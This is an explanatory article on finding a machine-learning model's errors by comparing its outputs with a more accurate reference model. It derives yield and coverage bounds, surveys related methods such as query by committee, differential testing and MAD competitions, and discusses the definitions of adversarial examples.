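# Finding a model's errors by comparing it with a more accurate model

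## What is disagreement search?

Disagreement search is a method of finding a machine-learning model's mistakes by comparing its answers with those of a more accurate model. An engineer runs both models on a large collection of inputs, keeps the inputs on which the answers differ, and asks people which answer is right. Because the second model is right more often, a good share of the disagreements should be mistakes by the first. The engineer needs only the models' answers, and people only have to check the inputs on which the models disagree.

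### Models, labels and confidence

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs "glove" or "starfish"; a text classifier might take a web page and output "hate speech" or "harmless". A classifier's accuracy is the share of inputs it puts in the correct class, and its error rate is the share it puts in the wrong one. Many classifiers also output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1, for the chosen class. In a neural network, this is usually the probability from the last layer. The confidence can be badly off, and a classifier may choose the wrong class with a confidence close to 1.

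Measuring accuracy requires labelled data, which are inputs that people have marked with the correct answer. Unlabelled data are the same kind of inputs without the answers, and they are much cheaper. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) observe in *I AM GOING MAD*, a paper on comparing image classifiers, that even a "large-scale" labelled test set holds only tens of thousands of images. They would like to compare classifiers on millions or billions.

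Labelling a random sample is also a poor way to find the errors of a model that is already fairly good, since the model gets most of the sample right. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives an example from web advertising. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier errs on 5% of the hateful pages and 5% of the harmless ones, inspectors would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find a single hateful page that it had passed as harmless. They would also find around 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong, whereas disagreement search uses a second model to find such errors.

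The target model is the one whose errors the engineer wants to find, and it is often the one in service. The reference model, used for comparison, is more accurate on average but not always right, so people make the final judgment. The target may stay in service despite being less accurate because the reference is too slow or too expensive to run on every incoming input, though practical to run once over a stored collection. The reference may also belong to somebody else, such as an attacker.

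### The procedure, followed through one photograph

Suppose a company sorts beach photographs with a small image classifier and has a larger, more accurate one that it can run only occasionally. It gathers half a million unlabelled photographs, called the pool. One shows a wet leather glove lying on the sand with its fingers spread.

The engineer runs both models on the whole pool. For this photograph, the target outputs "starfish" with a confidence of 0.93, and the reference outputs "glove" with a confidence of 0.88. No person has looked at the photograph yet.

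The engineer then compares the two models' answers and keeps the photograph of the glove because they differ. Setting aside every photograph on which the answers match also discards some mistakes. If both models had output "starfish", the engineer would have set aside the glove photograph too. An input on which both models give the same wrong answer is a shared error. The coverage of the search is the fraction of the target's errors in the pool that show up as disagreements.

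There may still be far more disagreements than people can examine, so the engineer has to select some of them. Wang and colleagues rank them by how far apart the two answers lie in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy from general to specific. By this measure, two kinds of water bird are close together, while a fountain and a church are much further apart. They also drop any image on which either model's confidence is below 0.8, then take a fixed number from the top of the list. The glove image would probably be selected, because both confidences clear the threshold and an animal confused with an article of clothing would probably rank high. The number of images that people must examine depends on where the engineer cuts the list, so a bigger pool takes more computing but no more human labour.

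People then decide which model is right, a step known as adjudication. Choosing the correct class out of a thousand is hard for a person, so Wang and colleagues instead ask two yes-or-no questions, here whether the picture contains a starfish and whether it contains a glove. The answers are no and yes, so the target is wrong. If they were yes and no, the reference would be wrong. If both were yes, because a real starfish lay next to the glove, the models would have named different objects in the same picture and neither would be wrong. If both were no, both models would be wrong (the object might be a sponge), and Wang and colleagues don't ask what the object really is.

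The last step is to use the result. Wang and colleagues used theirs to rank eleven image classifiers. A company with only one target model would more likely search for other photographs of gloves on sand, to learn whether it has found a single mistake or a systematic error, meaning a kind of input on which the model keeps failing for the same reason. It could also add the photograph to the training data with the correct label. It should not estimate the target's overall error rate directly from the selected images, because the selection favoured inputs on which something had gone wrong.

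### Ten times out of eleven

The yield of a disagreement search is the share of disagreements on which the target model is wrong. In *The Goodhart Game*, a LessWrong post, John Maxwell (2019) considers a target with 99% accuracy and a second model with 99.9% accuracy. He assumes their errors are uncorrelated, meaning that a mistake by one model makes a mistake by the other on the same input neither more nor less likely. Someone with access to both models can search for an input on which they disagree. Because the target's error rate is ten times the other model's, Maxwell writes, the target will be wrong on that input about 10 times out of 11, which is a yield of about 91%.

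An attacker can use every disagreement without checking any of them and fail about one time in eleven, which is good enough for his purposes. But if an engineer trying to repair the model used the reference model's answers to the disagreements as training labels, about one in eleven of those labels would be wrong.

Maxwell meant the search for disagreements as an illustration of how an adversary might find a model's errors, not as a testing tool. He was responding to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argues that most work on defending models against adversarial examples has no connection to any realistic security problem. Maxwell takes from it the point that a model with any classification error is in theory open to an adversary, and he concludes that completely solving the problem of adversarial examples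 would require 100% accuracy on every problem. He thought alignment researchers would do better to work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimises for it, and most of the post sketches a contest for that purpose. The figure of 10 in 11 depends on the accuracies and the lack of correlation, both of which he assumed without running an experiment.

The commenter Gurkenglas replied that the argument proves too much. A cat detector might also mistake close-ups of the sun for cats. A perfect detector would disagree with it about those close-ups, but they are nowhere near any picture that an attacker would plausibly start from, so in Gurkenglas's view they are not adversarial examples. Maxwell answered that he was using a broad definition, which includes any input that an adversary can find and the classifier gets wrong.

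### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Each man was using "adversarial example" in a recognised sense. The broad sense appears in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and others, which defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, adopt this wording and add that the input need not be special in itself, as long as an adversary supplied it. One of their examples is an advertisement that a spammer makes as an image to get past a filter, creating it from scratch rather than altering an innocent original.

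The narrow definition is older. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would alter its output. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong class l, they sought the change r with the smallest length ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every network and sample they tried, they found an altered image that looked almost the same as the original but that the network misclassified. They called these images adversarial examples.

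The narrow sense is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens by defining an adversarial example as the result of "a well-crafted, small perturbation" of a natural input. The OpenAI post gives the broad definition but then immediately describes a small-perturbation attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which adding a faint calculated pattern to a picture of a panda causes a classifier to output "gibbon". Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the literature has no consistent definition and that theirs is wider than most.

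The photograph of the glove is an adversarial example only in the broad sense, because nobody made it by altering an image that the target got right. The word "designed" fits a little loosely, since the engineer found the photograph and did not make it. But she chose it because the target gets it wrong, and by Gilmer and colleagues' interpretation, or Maxwell's, an attacker who did the same would have an adversarial example.

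### Older forms of the idea

Researchers in other fields had been using disagreement between models or programs for decades before Maxwell's post, for purposes that differ in instructive ways.

Query by committee is the classic version of disagreement search in active learning, where a learning program chooses which examples people should label. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) train several "students" on the same labelled examples. Each student is a randomly chosen setting of the model's weights that fits all the examples so far. The algorithm finds an input that half the students classify as positive and half as negative, gets the correct label from a "teacher", adds the example to the training set, and repeats. A good query rules out about half of the weight settings that are still possible. In the paper's simplest example, a student must locate a hidden number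 between 0 and 1 by asking whether various points lie above or below it. If the points are chosen at random, the average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of questions. If the student always picks the middle of the remaining interval, each question halves the interval, so the error falls exponentially.

In query by committee, all the students have learned from the same examples, none is known to be more accurate than the rest, and their disagreements determine the next training example. Attenberg and colleagues argue that query by committee and similar methods therefore lead people to cases about which a model is already uncertain, and away from those where it is confident and wrong. Wang and colleagues instead use a confidence threshold that keeps only the disagreements in which both models are confident. In both query by committee and disagreement search, disagreements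 take longer to find as the models improve. Seung and colleagues drew random inputs in their simulations until two students disagreed, and they note that the wait grows in inverse proportion to the error rate.

Software testing poses a different problem, because a computer can generate millions of test programs but somebody has to know the correct result of each one. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL got round this by feeding the same generated program to several compilers for the language C. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run.) If one compiler gave a different result from the others, there might be a bug. Other software then shortened the test program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few. A person had to examine what was left, because the C standard leaves some matters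 open and two correct compilers can differ. The engineers did not assume that the other compilers were better than their own. McKeeman reports that most of the bugs were in those other compilers, although the team also found and corrected a significant number in DIGITAL's code. Because no compiler was known to be more accurate, the engineers could use a disagreement to locate a possible bug, but they had little indication of which compiler was wrong.

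The method closest to disagreement search comes from the study of perception. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) tests which of two formulas better predicts how people see something, such as how bad a distorted picture looks. A computer generates two pictures that one formula scores as equally good and the other scores as differently as possible. If people easily see a difference in quality, the formula that scored the pictures as equal has failed. The formulas then swap roles. In one experiment, five people judged 200 such pairs, made to compare mean squared error (the average squared difference between pixels) with an index of structural similarity. At medium and high levels of distortion, people could tell apart the pairs with equal mean squared error much more reliably than the pairs with equal structural similarity, so the structural index did better.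 Wang and Simoncelli caution that such a contest can refute a model but never prove one correct, and that both models may fail.

Wang and colleagues kept this aim, and the acronym, when they turned to image classifiers. They searched 168,000 Flickr photographs for test images instead of generating them. This avoided a drawback that Wang and Simoncelli had listed in their own method, which is that generated images may look highly unnatural.

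## When two models disagree, how often is the weaker one wrong?

Yield and coverage depend on the target's error rate, the reference's error rate, and the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. Maxwell set that share by assuming that the errors were uncorrelated, but he didn't need to, because the two error rates determine a minimum yield however the errors overlap. His figure of 10 in 11 is exactly that minimum.

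### Two possible answers

Let e_t be the share of inputs that the target gets wrong, e_r the smaller share that the reference gets wrong, and b the share that both get wrong. The easiest case is a classifier with only two possible answers, such as "hateful" and "harmless". The models agree when both are right about an input, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. So when they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong.

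The target alone is wrong on e_t − b of the inputs, and the reference alone is wrong on e_r − b. It follows that:

disagreement rate = e_t + e_r − 2b

yield = (e_t − b) / (e_t + e_r − 2b)

coverage = (e_t − b) / e_t

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a more general form of the first line, for one model compared with a group of models. In a small example from the paper, two models are each wrong on two of four inputs, with one mistake in common. The formula gives a disagreement rate of 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, which matches the two inputs on which the models disagree.

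In that example, each model is wrong in one of the two disagreements, so the yield is 50%. The yield is also 50% for any two equally accurate models that disagree at all, because when e_t = e_r, the numerator of the yield formula is half the denominator for any b. McKeeman's compiler engineers were in roughly this position.

For unequal models, b can't exceed e_r, because the models can't share more errors than the reference makes. Coverage falls as b rises, to a minimum of 1 − e_r/e_t at b = e_r. Yield rises as b rises. Suppose the error rates stay the same but the models have one more mistake in common. The disagreements then lose one case where the target was wrong and one where the reference was wrong. There were fewer cases where the reference was wrong, so removing one of each raises the share in which the target was wrong. Yield is therefore lowest when the models have no mistakes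 in common, where it equals e_t / (e_t + e_r).

### A pool of one million inputs

At Maxwell's error rates, 1% for the target and 0.1% for the reference, the target makes 10,000 errors on one million inputs and the reference makes 1,000. The table gives the results for a two-class task at four degrees of overlap between the two models' errors.

| Overlap of the errors | Both wrong (hidden) | Disagreements | Target wrong | Reference wrong | Yield | Coverage |
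|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Independent | 10 | 10,980 | 9,990 | 990 | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| Half the reference's errors | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% | 95% |
| All the reference's errors | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

The ten-to-one ratio compares all the target's errors with all the reference's, so strictly speaking, it applies only to the first row. Assuming the two models' errors are independent changes the answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

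Real models' errors probably overlap, since a blurred or badly cropped photograph is hard for any classifier. Overlap makes each disagreement more likely to be a target error, but it also makes the search miss more of the target's errors. Every disagreement in the last row is a target error, yet labelling them all would still miss 1,000 others, because the two models agree on those.

Someone who knows both error rates can estimate the overlap before labelling anything in the pool, because with two classes b = (e_t + e_r − disagreement rate) / 2. A count of 10,000 disagreements would match the third row. Even when the error rates are unknown, their average must be at least half the disagreement rate, because every disagreement requires at least one mistake. If the models disagree on 1.1% of the pool and the target is the worse of the two, its error rate must be at least 0.55%. Madani, Pennock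 and Flake (2004) use the disagreement rate between two independently trained two-class models as a lower bound on error, in a procedure they call co-validation.

Two models with the same error rate e can disagree on as few as none of the inputs or as many as a share of 2e. AIhub's *assessing generalization of sgd via disagreement* (2022) reports that two copies of a network, trained with different starting weights and data order, often disagree on about as many new inputs as either gets wrong. Under the two-class formula, that happens when the copies share half their errors. The pattern held across many pairs of training and test environments but not all, so an engineer can't count on it.

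The floors are only as accurate as the error rates used to compute them. Suppose the reference got 10 of the engineer's 10,000 labelled inputs wrong. Its measured error rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Even if the target's error rate is exactly 1%, the floor on yield could then be anywhere from 84% to 95%. The ratio of the two rates also matters far more than either rate alone. If the target errs on 5% of inputs and the reference on 4%, the floor is 56% on yield and only 20% on coverage.

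### More than two answers

Two image classifiers with a thousand classes can both be wrong and still disagree. For the photograph of the glove, the target might output "starfish" while the reference outputs "sock". We can split b into s, the share of inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer, and w, the share on which they give different wrong answers. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) uses a similar split in a proof about pairs from a collection of classifiers, separating disagreements in which one model is right from those in which neither is.

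Only the inputs in s are shared errors in the sense used here, because those in w appear as disagreements. The target is wrong on every input in w, so the formulas become:

yield = (e_t − s) / (e_t + e_r − 2s − w)

coverage = 1 − s/e_t

For inputs drawn at random, with one correct label each, yield is at least e_t / (e_t + e_r) and coverage is at least 1 − e_r/e_t, for any number of classes. These bounds hold because a larger w only reduces the denominator of the yield formula, and s still can't exceed e_r.

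Extra classes can help quite a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong on a question from the HELM collection of language-model tests, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the same rate applied to the last row of the table, 400 of the 1,000 hidden errors would become disagreements, which would raise coverage from 90% to 94% and keep yield at 100%.

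The reference would be right on only 9,000 of those 9,400 disagreements, though. With many classes, yield no longer equals the share of disagreements that the reference gets right. If an engineer used the reference's answers to these inputs as training labels, about 4% of the labels would be wrong, even though the target was wrong on every disagreement.

### How often the weaker model is right

When the reference is only slightly better than the target, the floor on yield is close to 50%, which isn't very informative. A tighter estimate requires a measure of how much the errors of actual models overlap. Mania and Sra (2020) provide one in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, which explains why plotting many models' accuracy on a new test set against their accuracy on the old one gives points close to a line. They show that this must happen if the two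 test sets are similar enough and a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong.

They call the probability of that second event the dominance probability, written δ here. For disagreement search, it is the probability that the target is right and the reference is wrong. Let Δ be the accuracy gap, e_t − e_r. The reference must be right where the target is wrong often enough to make up for δ and still come out ahead by Δ, so that happens with probability δ + Δ. Exactly one model is right with probability 2δ + Δ, and among those inputs the target is the wrong one in a share of

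(δ + Δ) / (2δ + Δ)

This equals the yield when there are two classes. With more classes, it underestimates the yield because it leaves out the disagreements in which both models are wrong.

Mania and Sra measured δ for every pair among 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The models' accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%. δ was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of them. It also fell as the accuracy gap between the two models grew, so there were fewer images that only the weaker model got right.

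If the target has 70% accuracy and the reference has 80%, then Δ = 0.10. With δ = 0.04, the target is wrong in 0.14/0.18, or 78%, of the cases where exactly one model is right. If the models' errors were independent, δ would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the share would be only 63%. If their errors didn't overlap at all, it would be 60%, the minimum. The similarity of real image classifiers raises the share well above this minimum, but it also means that they make more errors on the same images. With δ at 0.04, both models are wrong on 16% of all images, so the disagreements are certain to include only 47% of the target's errors, compared with 80% under independence. The disagreements will also include some of the remaining errors, because the two models sometimes give different wrong answers, but the formula can't be used to calculate how many.

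A small accuracy gap gives a much worse result. With Δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the target is wrong in 0.06/0.11 of the disagreements, or 55%, which is not much better than a coin toss. To reach 90% by this formula, the accuracy gap has to be eight times the dominance probability. Maxwell's pair reaches it easily because δ can't exceed the reference's error rate, which is only one in a thousand. For two classifiers with accuracies of 79% and 80%, δ can be much larger because the better one is wrong on 20% of inputs.

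Language models show the same dependence on the gap. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and counted "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. With the old version as the target and the new one as the reference, δ measures these flips. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 produced 365 negative flips and raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, or about 63 questions. The new version therefore corrected about 428 of the old one's mistakes, so the old version was wrong in 54% of the cases where exactly one was right. The same calculation gives 65% for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, with 274 flips and a gain of 8.2 points, and 75% for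 the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, with 217 flips and a gain of 14.2 points.

As a share of all 3,000 questions, δ was about 0.12, 0.09 and 0.07 for those three updates. These values are mostly higher than those for the ImageNet pairs, even though each comparison was between members of one model family. Sheng and Lu report flip rates between 25% and 29%, but those are shares of the questions that the old model got right, so they aren't directly comparable. The models answered without working through the problem first, and all of them got more than 40% of the questions wrong. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were both wrong on roughly 1,330 questions. Wherever they chose different wrong options, comparing them would still have revealed the target's mistake, so the full yield must have been higher than 54%.

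Standard models tend to have low dominance probabilities, but there are exceptions among other kinds of models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) repeated the ImageNet comparison with two unusual models added. One was CLIP, which had learned from images and their captions, not from ImageNet's labels. The other had learned from a much larger image collection, and the researchers stopped its further training on ImageNet partway through. Both had higher dominance probabilities than any of the standard models. After full training on ImageNet, their dominance probabilities were closer to those of the standard models.

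Andreassen and colleagues think the standard models share a scale of difficulty: all of them get the easy images right, and only the more accurate ones get the harder images right. The unusual models seem to have a different scale. Every standard model got the same 4.8% of images wrong, and the partly trained model classified 237 of these correctly, about a tenth. The 237 images were spread over 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern in them. If the target and the reference are trained as differently as this, δ will be higher and the yield will be closer to the floor than the ImageNet figures suggest, but the comparison will miss fewer of the target's errors.

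### What breaks the bounds

The floors apply to all the disagreements in a random sample, or to a random selection of those disagreements. The inputs must come from the same source as the labelled data on which the engineer measured e_t and e_r, and each input must have one correct label. Most real searches break at least one of these conditions, and the yield can then be higher or lower than the formulas allow.

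The requirement of one correct label fails when two different answers are both acceptable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a way of testing many language models on the same application, treats a disagreement only as a reason to look further, since several outputs may satisfy the same task. In one direction of the project, a disagreement still exposed the first wrong program translation that had passed the checks, after a second model was tried for reasons of cost. But harmless differences can outnumber real mistakes. Suppose 1% of the photographs in the million-image pool show two objects, like the glove and the starfish lying side by side, and each model names a different one. That adds 10,000 disagreements in which neither model is wrong. In the first row of the table, yield would fall from 91% to 48%.

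Wang and colleagues ranked disagreements by how far apart the two answers were. With such a ranking, the models' error rates don't determine how many of the top disagreements are the target's mistakes. If the reference made few mistakes but they were large, its 1,000 errors could fill the first 1,000 places, and the yield among the images that people saw would be zero. That is an extreme case, and a ranking may just as well favour the target's mistakes.

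The size of a disagreement can also depend on things other than error. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of a small language model that store its weights with different numbers of bits. One score measured how far apart two copies' probabilities were across the answer options. Between the 3-bit and 8-bit copies, this score tended to be lower where the 8-bit copy was more uncertain (a rank correlation of −0.41). Between the 6-bit and 8-bit copies, it tended to be higher (0.41). The paper concludes that such a score mixes the model's own uncertainty with the damage done by storing the weights with fewer bits. These numbers don't apply to separate models, but a ranking of disagreements between a weaker and a stronger model could easily have the same problem.

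Filtering by confidence also changes the proportions. In the first row of the table, a threshold of 0.8 might keep 500 of the 10,000 target errors, because the target usually has low confidence when it is wrong, and 600 of the 1,000 reference errors, because the reference usually does not. Yield would then be 45% and coverage 5%. The filter would have the opposite effect if the reference had low confidence in its own mistakes. Whether it does seems to depend on the task. Sheng and Lu tested how well the new model's confidence identifies negative flips, using a score in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the score was between 0.82 and 0.85. On a set of harder mathematics problems, it was as low as 0.57 for one update. Over all MMLU-Pro questions, without using labels to select those the old model got right, it was only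 0.59 to 0.63. An engineer can reasonably hope that a threshold on the reference's confidence will remove many of its errors from a multiple-choice test, but has less reason to expect this on other tasks.

The bounds also fail if a program constructs the inputs. Maxwell wrote of searching "the input space" for a disagreement. The bounds apply if that search draws inputs at random from the usual source and stops at the first disagreement. They don't apply if an optimiser adjusts the pixels until the models differ, because it may produce images on which nobody has measured either model, and it may have exploited a weakness in the reference as easily as one in the target. People have to judge inputs made this way to measure the yield.

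An ordinary pool of photographs that differs from the test set can have a milder form of the same defect. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on one of them, according to Mania and Sra's summary. Accuracy also depended strongly on selection frequency, the share of human labellers who had picked an image as an example of its class. If both of the models in the table lost 12 points on a new pool, their error rates would be 13% and 12.1%. The floor on yield would drop from 91% to 52%, and the floor on coverage from 90% to 7%.

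Some shifts in the pool raise the yield instead. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because a group of standard classifiers got them wrong. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) finds that many models with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet get almost none of these photographs right. If the target were one of those models, almost every disagreement on this pool would be a target error, whatever the ratio of the error rates on ordinary images.

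When the pool changes, the ranking of the two models is more likely to stay the same than their error rates are. The near-linear trends that Mania and Sra set out to explain have an upward slope, so a reference that is clearly better on the old data will usually be better on the new data too. If it is, the yield across all disagreements in a random sample of the new pool will stay above one half, but it may not stay at ten in eleven. To estimate the actual yield, the engineer can have people adjudicate a random sample from the list of disagreements the search produced. If the true yield is about 90%, a sample of 200 will estimate it to within roughly four percentage points.

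## How is a pool of real inputs searched?

Anyone searching a pool has to decide which inputs to collect, how to score a disagreement, how many disagreements to show to people, and how to avoid showing them the same mistake repeatedly. Wang and colleagues made all of these decisions in their study of image classifiers, the Maximum Discrepancy (MAD) competition. Their eleven classifiers date from 2014 to 2019, so the results are out of date, but later researchers have reused the procedure on other kinds of model with fairly modest changes.

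### Filling the pool

Wang and colleagues wanted ordinary photographs that were independent of ImageNet, so they took only images uploaded to Flickr after 2013. They covered 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out classes that were rare, abstract or had changed a lot since 2012. This gave them 168,000 images, roughly three times as many as ImageNet's validation set. They didn't clean the pool, because a duplicate or a cartoon does no harm unless the search selects it, and a person can then reject it.

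Real text inputs are harder to collect, partly because language models may have seen any public test question during training. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, started from 3,000 benchmark questions and instructions for each of four kinds of task and used a program to rewrite them repeatedly, producing 30,000 instructions per task. Rewriting makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answer, but the pool no longer consists strictly of real inputs, and some of the errors may be ones that no user would run into. A company that wants to know which mistakes its customers see would do better to draw the pool from customers' own photographs or questions.

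### Scoring a disagreement

The simplest score is 1 if the two models give different labels and 0 if they give the same one. It can't rank the disagreements, though. Confusing a chihuahua with another breed of dog gets the same score as confusing it with a watermelon. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the two labels in the WordNet hierarchy:

d(x) = Σ w(e), summed over the links e on the shortest path between the two labels

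w(e) ∝ 2^(−l), where l is the depth of the upper end of the link

Each step down the hierarchy halves the weight of a link. Suppose two labels each lie three links below the concept that joins them. If that concept is at depth 2 and the weights are exactly 2^(−l), the distance is 2 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 0.875. If it is at depth 8, the distance is only about 0.014. Both paths have six links, so counting links would treat the two disagreements as equally serious. With the weights that Wang and colleagues used, the fountain and the church are 0.0859 apart and the two water birds only 0.0037.

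Wang and colleagues had two reasons for their confidence threshold of 0.8. First, a classifier that is wrong with low confidence is probably near the boundary between two classes, and they thought such a mistake would reveal less about how to improve it. Second, some Flickr images show nothing from ImageNet's classes, so any answer would be wrong. The threshold removes many of these images, and they count the rest as hard counterexamples. They concede that the confidence values don't have a sound basis. The threshold does little harm when ranking classifiers, but it makes a search for errors miss those made with lower confidence.

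Models that produce free text rarely give identical answers, so a search needs some measure of how different two answers are. Feng and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and chose the instructions for which the two models' embeddings were least similar. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid generating a second answer at all. They give the target's answer to the second model and calculate how improbable that model makes it:

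perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and p_t is the probability that the second model assigns to token t, given the question and the tokens before it. If an answer has two tokens and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. If it gives both a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. The calculation takes little compute, but a correct answer can get a high perplexity if the second model would have phrased it differently.

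A reward model is a model that scores a language model's responses according to how much people are likely to prefer them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compare reward models A and B on two responses, a₁ and a₂, to the same prompt. After rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1, they look for the largest values of

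|[s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)]|

A high score doesn't always mean that the models prefer different responses. If A prefers the first response by 0.8 and B prefers it by 0.1, the formula gives 0.7. If A prefers the first by 0.2 and B prefers the second by 0.2, the formula gives only 0.4, even though the models now disagree about which response is better. Someone using the formula to find errors could first drop the pairs for which both models prefer the same response.

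### Deciding how many to keep

Wang and colleagues kept the 30 highest-scoring images for each pair of classifiers. Eleven classifiers make 55 pairs, so people had 1,650 images to label, about 1% of the pool. When they recalculated the final ranking with fewer images per pair, it stayed close to the original (a rank correlation above 0.90) as long as they used more than 15. Feng and colleagues kept ten instructions per pair of language models and found that the ranking was stable with six.

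They also compared this selection with random sampling, using seven language models and a pool of mathematics problems. The selected problems ranked the models in nearly the same order as their accuracy on the full GSM8K test of school mathematics, with only the bottom two swapped. With randomly chosen problems, the second-best model came fifth. This one small comparison suggests that a few chosen disagreements can separate models better than a few random questions.

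The ranking of classifiers can become stable before the search has found most kinds of error. Fifteen images may be enough to show that one classifier is worse than another, yet include none of the worse one's mistakes about gloves. To find errors, it seems more sensible to keep going down the list as long as new kinds of mistake appear.

### Avoiding thirty versions of one mistake

The top of the list tends to be repetitive. In *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found this with semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. Among the 30 images on which two leading models differed most, dining tables and potted plants appeared repeatedly, often filling the entire picture.

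Two rules fixed this. The first was to search each class separately, so that the worst disagreement about boats would be found even if those about tables were worse. The second was to discard images in which the object was unusually large or small, meaning outside the middle half of sizes for its class in the training data. A bird had to cover between 2.1% and 14.8% of the image, and a bus between 16.7% and 45%.

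Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule and kept at most three images to which a classifier gave the same label. This stops one class from dominating, but three nearly identical photographs could still get through. Feng and colleagues instead compared the inputs directly. They picked instructions one at a time, each time choosing the x that minimised

M(answer 1, answer 2) + λ M(x, instructions already chosen)

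where M measures similarity in meaning and λ sets how much variety counts. Without the second term, four of the ten writing instructions that they selected for one comparison were about poetry. With it, almost every instruction was a different kind of task.

Another option is to sort the disagreements into types and sample from each. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes four language models that coded public comments by theme and stance. The researchers drew 40 comments for human labelling, balanced across four groups. Three groups were types of disagreement, and the fourth, the only one that could contain shared errors, was made up of comments on which the models had reached a consensus.

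All of these rules remove disagreements that would otherwise rank highly. The removed cases are worth keeping, because twenty near-identical failures clutter a ranking but may be good evidence of a systematic error.

### What the MAD competition found

Five graduate students with expertise in computer vision labelled the 1,650 images, and the majority answer decided each label. If more than three students had difficulty with an image, the researchers replaced it with the next on the list. Only one classifier was right in 53.5% of cases, both answers were acceptable in 32.9%, and both were wrong in 13.6%.

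At least one classifier was therefore wrong on 67% of the images. The yield could not have exceeded 67%, even if the less accurate model had been the wrong one every time only one model was wrong. When both answers were acceptable, the photograph usually contained two objects, such as a mortar full of guacamole. The scoring rule probably made such photographs more common, since two good classifiers are most likely to give confident and very different labels when the picture contains two very different things. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the pool to images with a single prominent object. That would save the labellers some work, but it would also exclude the cluttered scenes in which many real mistakes probably occur.

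The competition compared every classifier with every other, without a reference model, and an image counted against whichever classifier people found to be wrong. For each pair, Wang and colleagues divided one classifier's accuracy on the pair's 30 images by its opponent's accuracy on the same images. A classifier that got 20 right against an opponent's 10 would have a ratio of 2. They then combined all the ratios into a ranking, giving more credit for doing well against a strong opponent.

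The final ranking was close to the order of accuracy on ImageNet, with a reported rank correlation of 0.89 (the ranks in the paper's table give 0.87). The two most accurate classifiers took the top two places, in reverse order. PNASNet-5-Large fell from third to seventh, and VGG16BN finished above ResNet101 despite being four percentage points less accurate on ImageNet. Each comparison used only 30 images, and both models were right on a third of all images, so a change of one or two places shouldn't be given much weight.

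For someone looking for errors, the images are more useful than the ranking. Wang and colleagues describe several kinds of failure:

- Some classifiers inferred an object from its surroundings. They labelled underwater scenes "snorkel", basketball courts "basketball" and slices of toast "toaster", with high confidence, when the object itself wasn't there.
- Others relied on colour, shape or texture and ignored everything in the picture that pointed to a different answer.
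- Many failed on unusual examples of a familiar class. The manhole covers that the search selected had odd colours, heavy shadows, objects in front of them or strange camera angles, whereas those in ImageNet's validation set mostly sat in the middle of a plain background.

The classifier WSL-ResNeXt101 tended to label the object in the foreground, while EfficientNet-B7 more often labeled something in the background.

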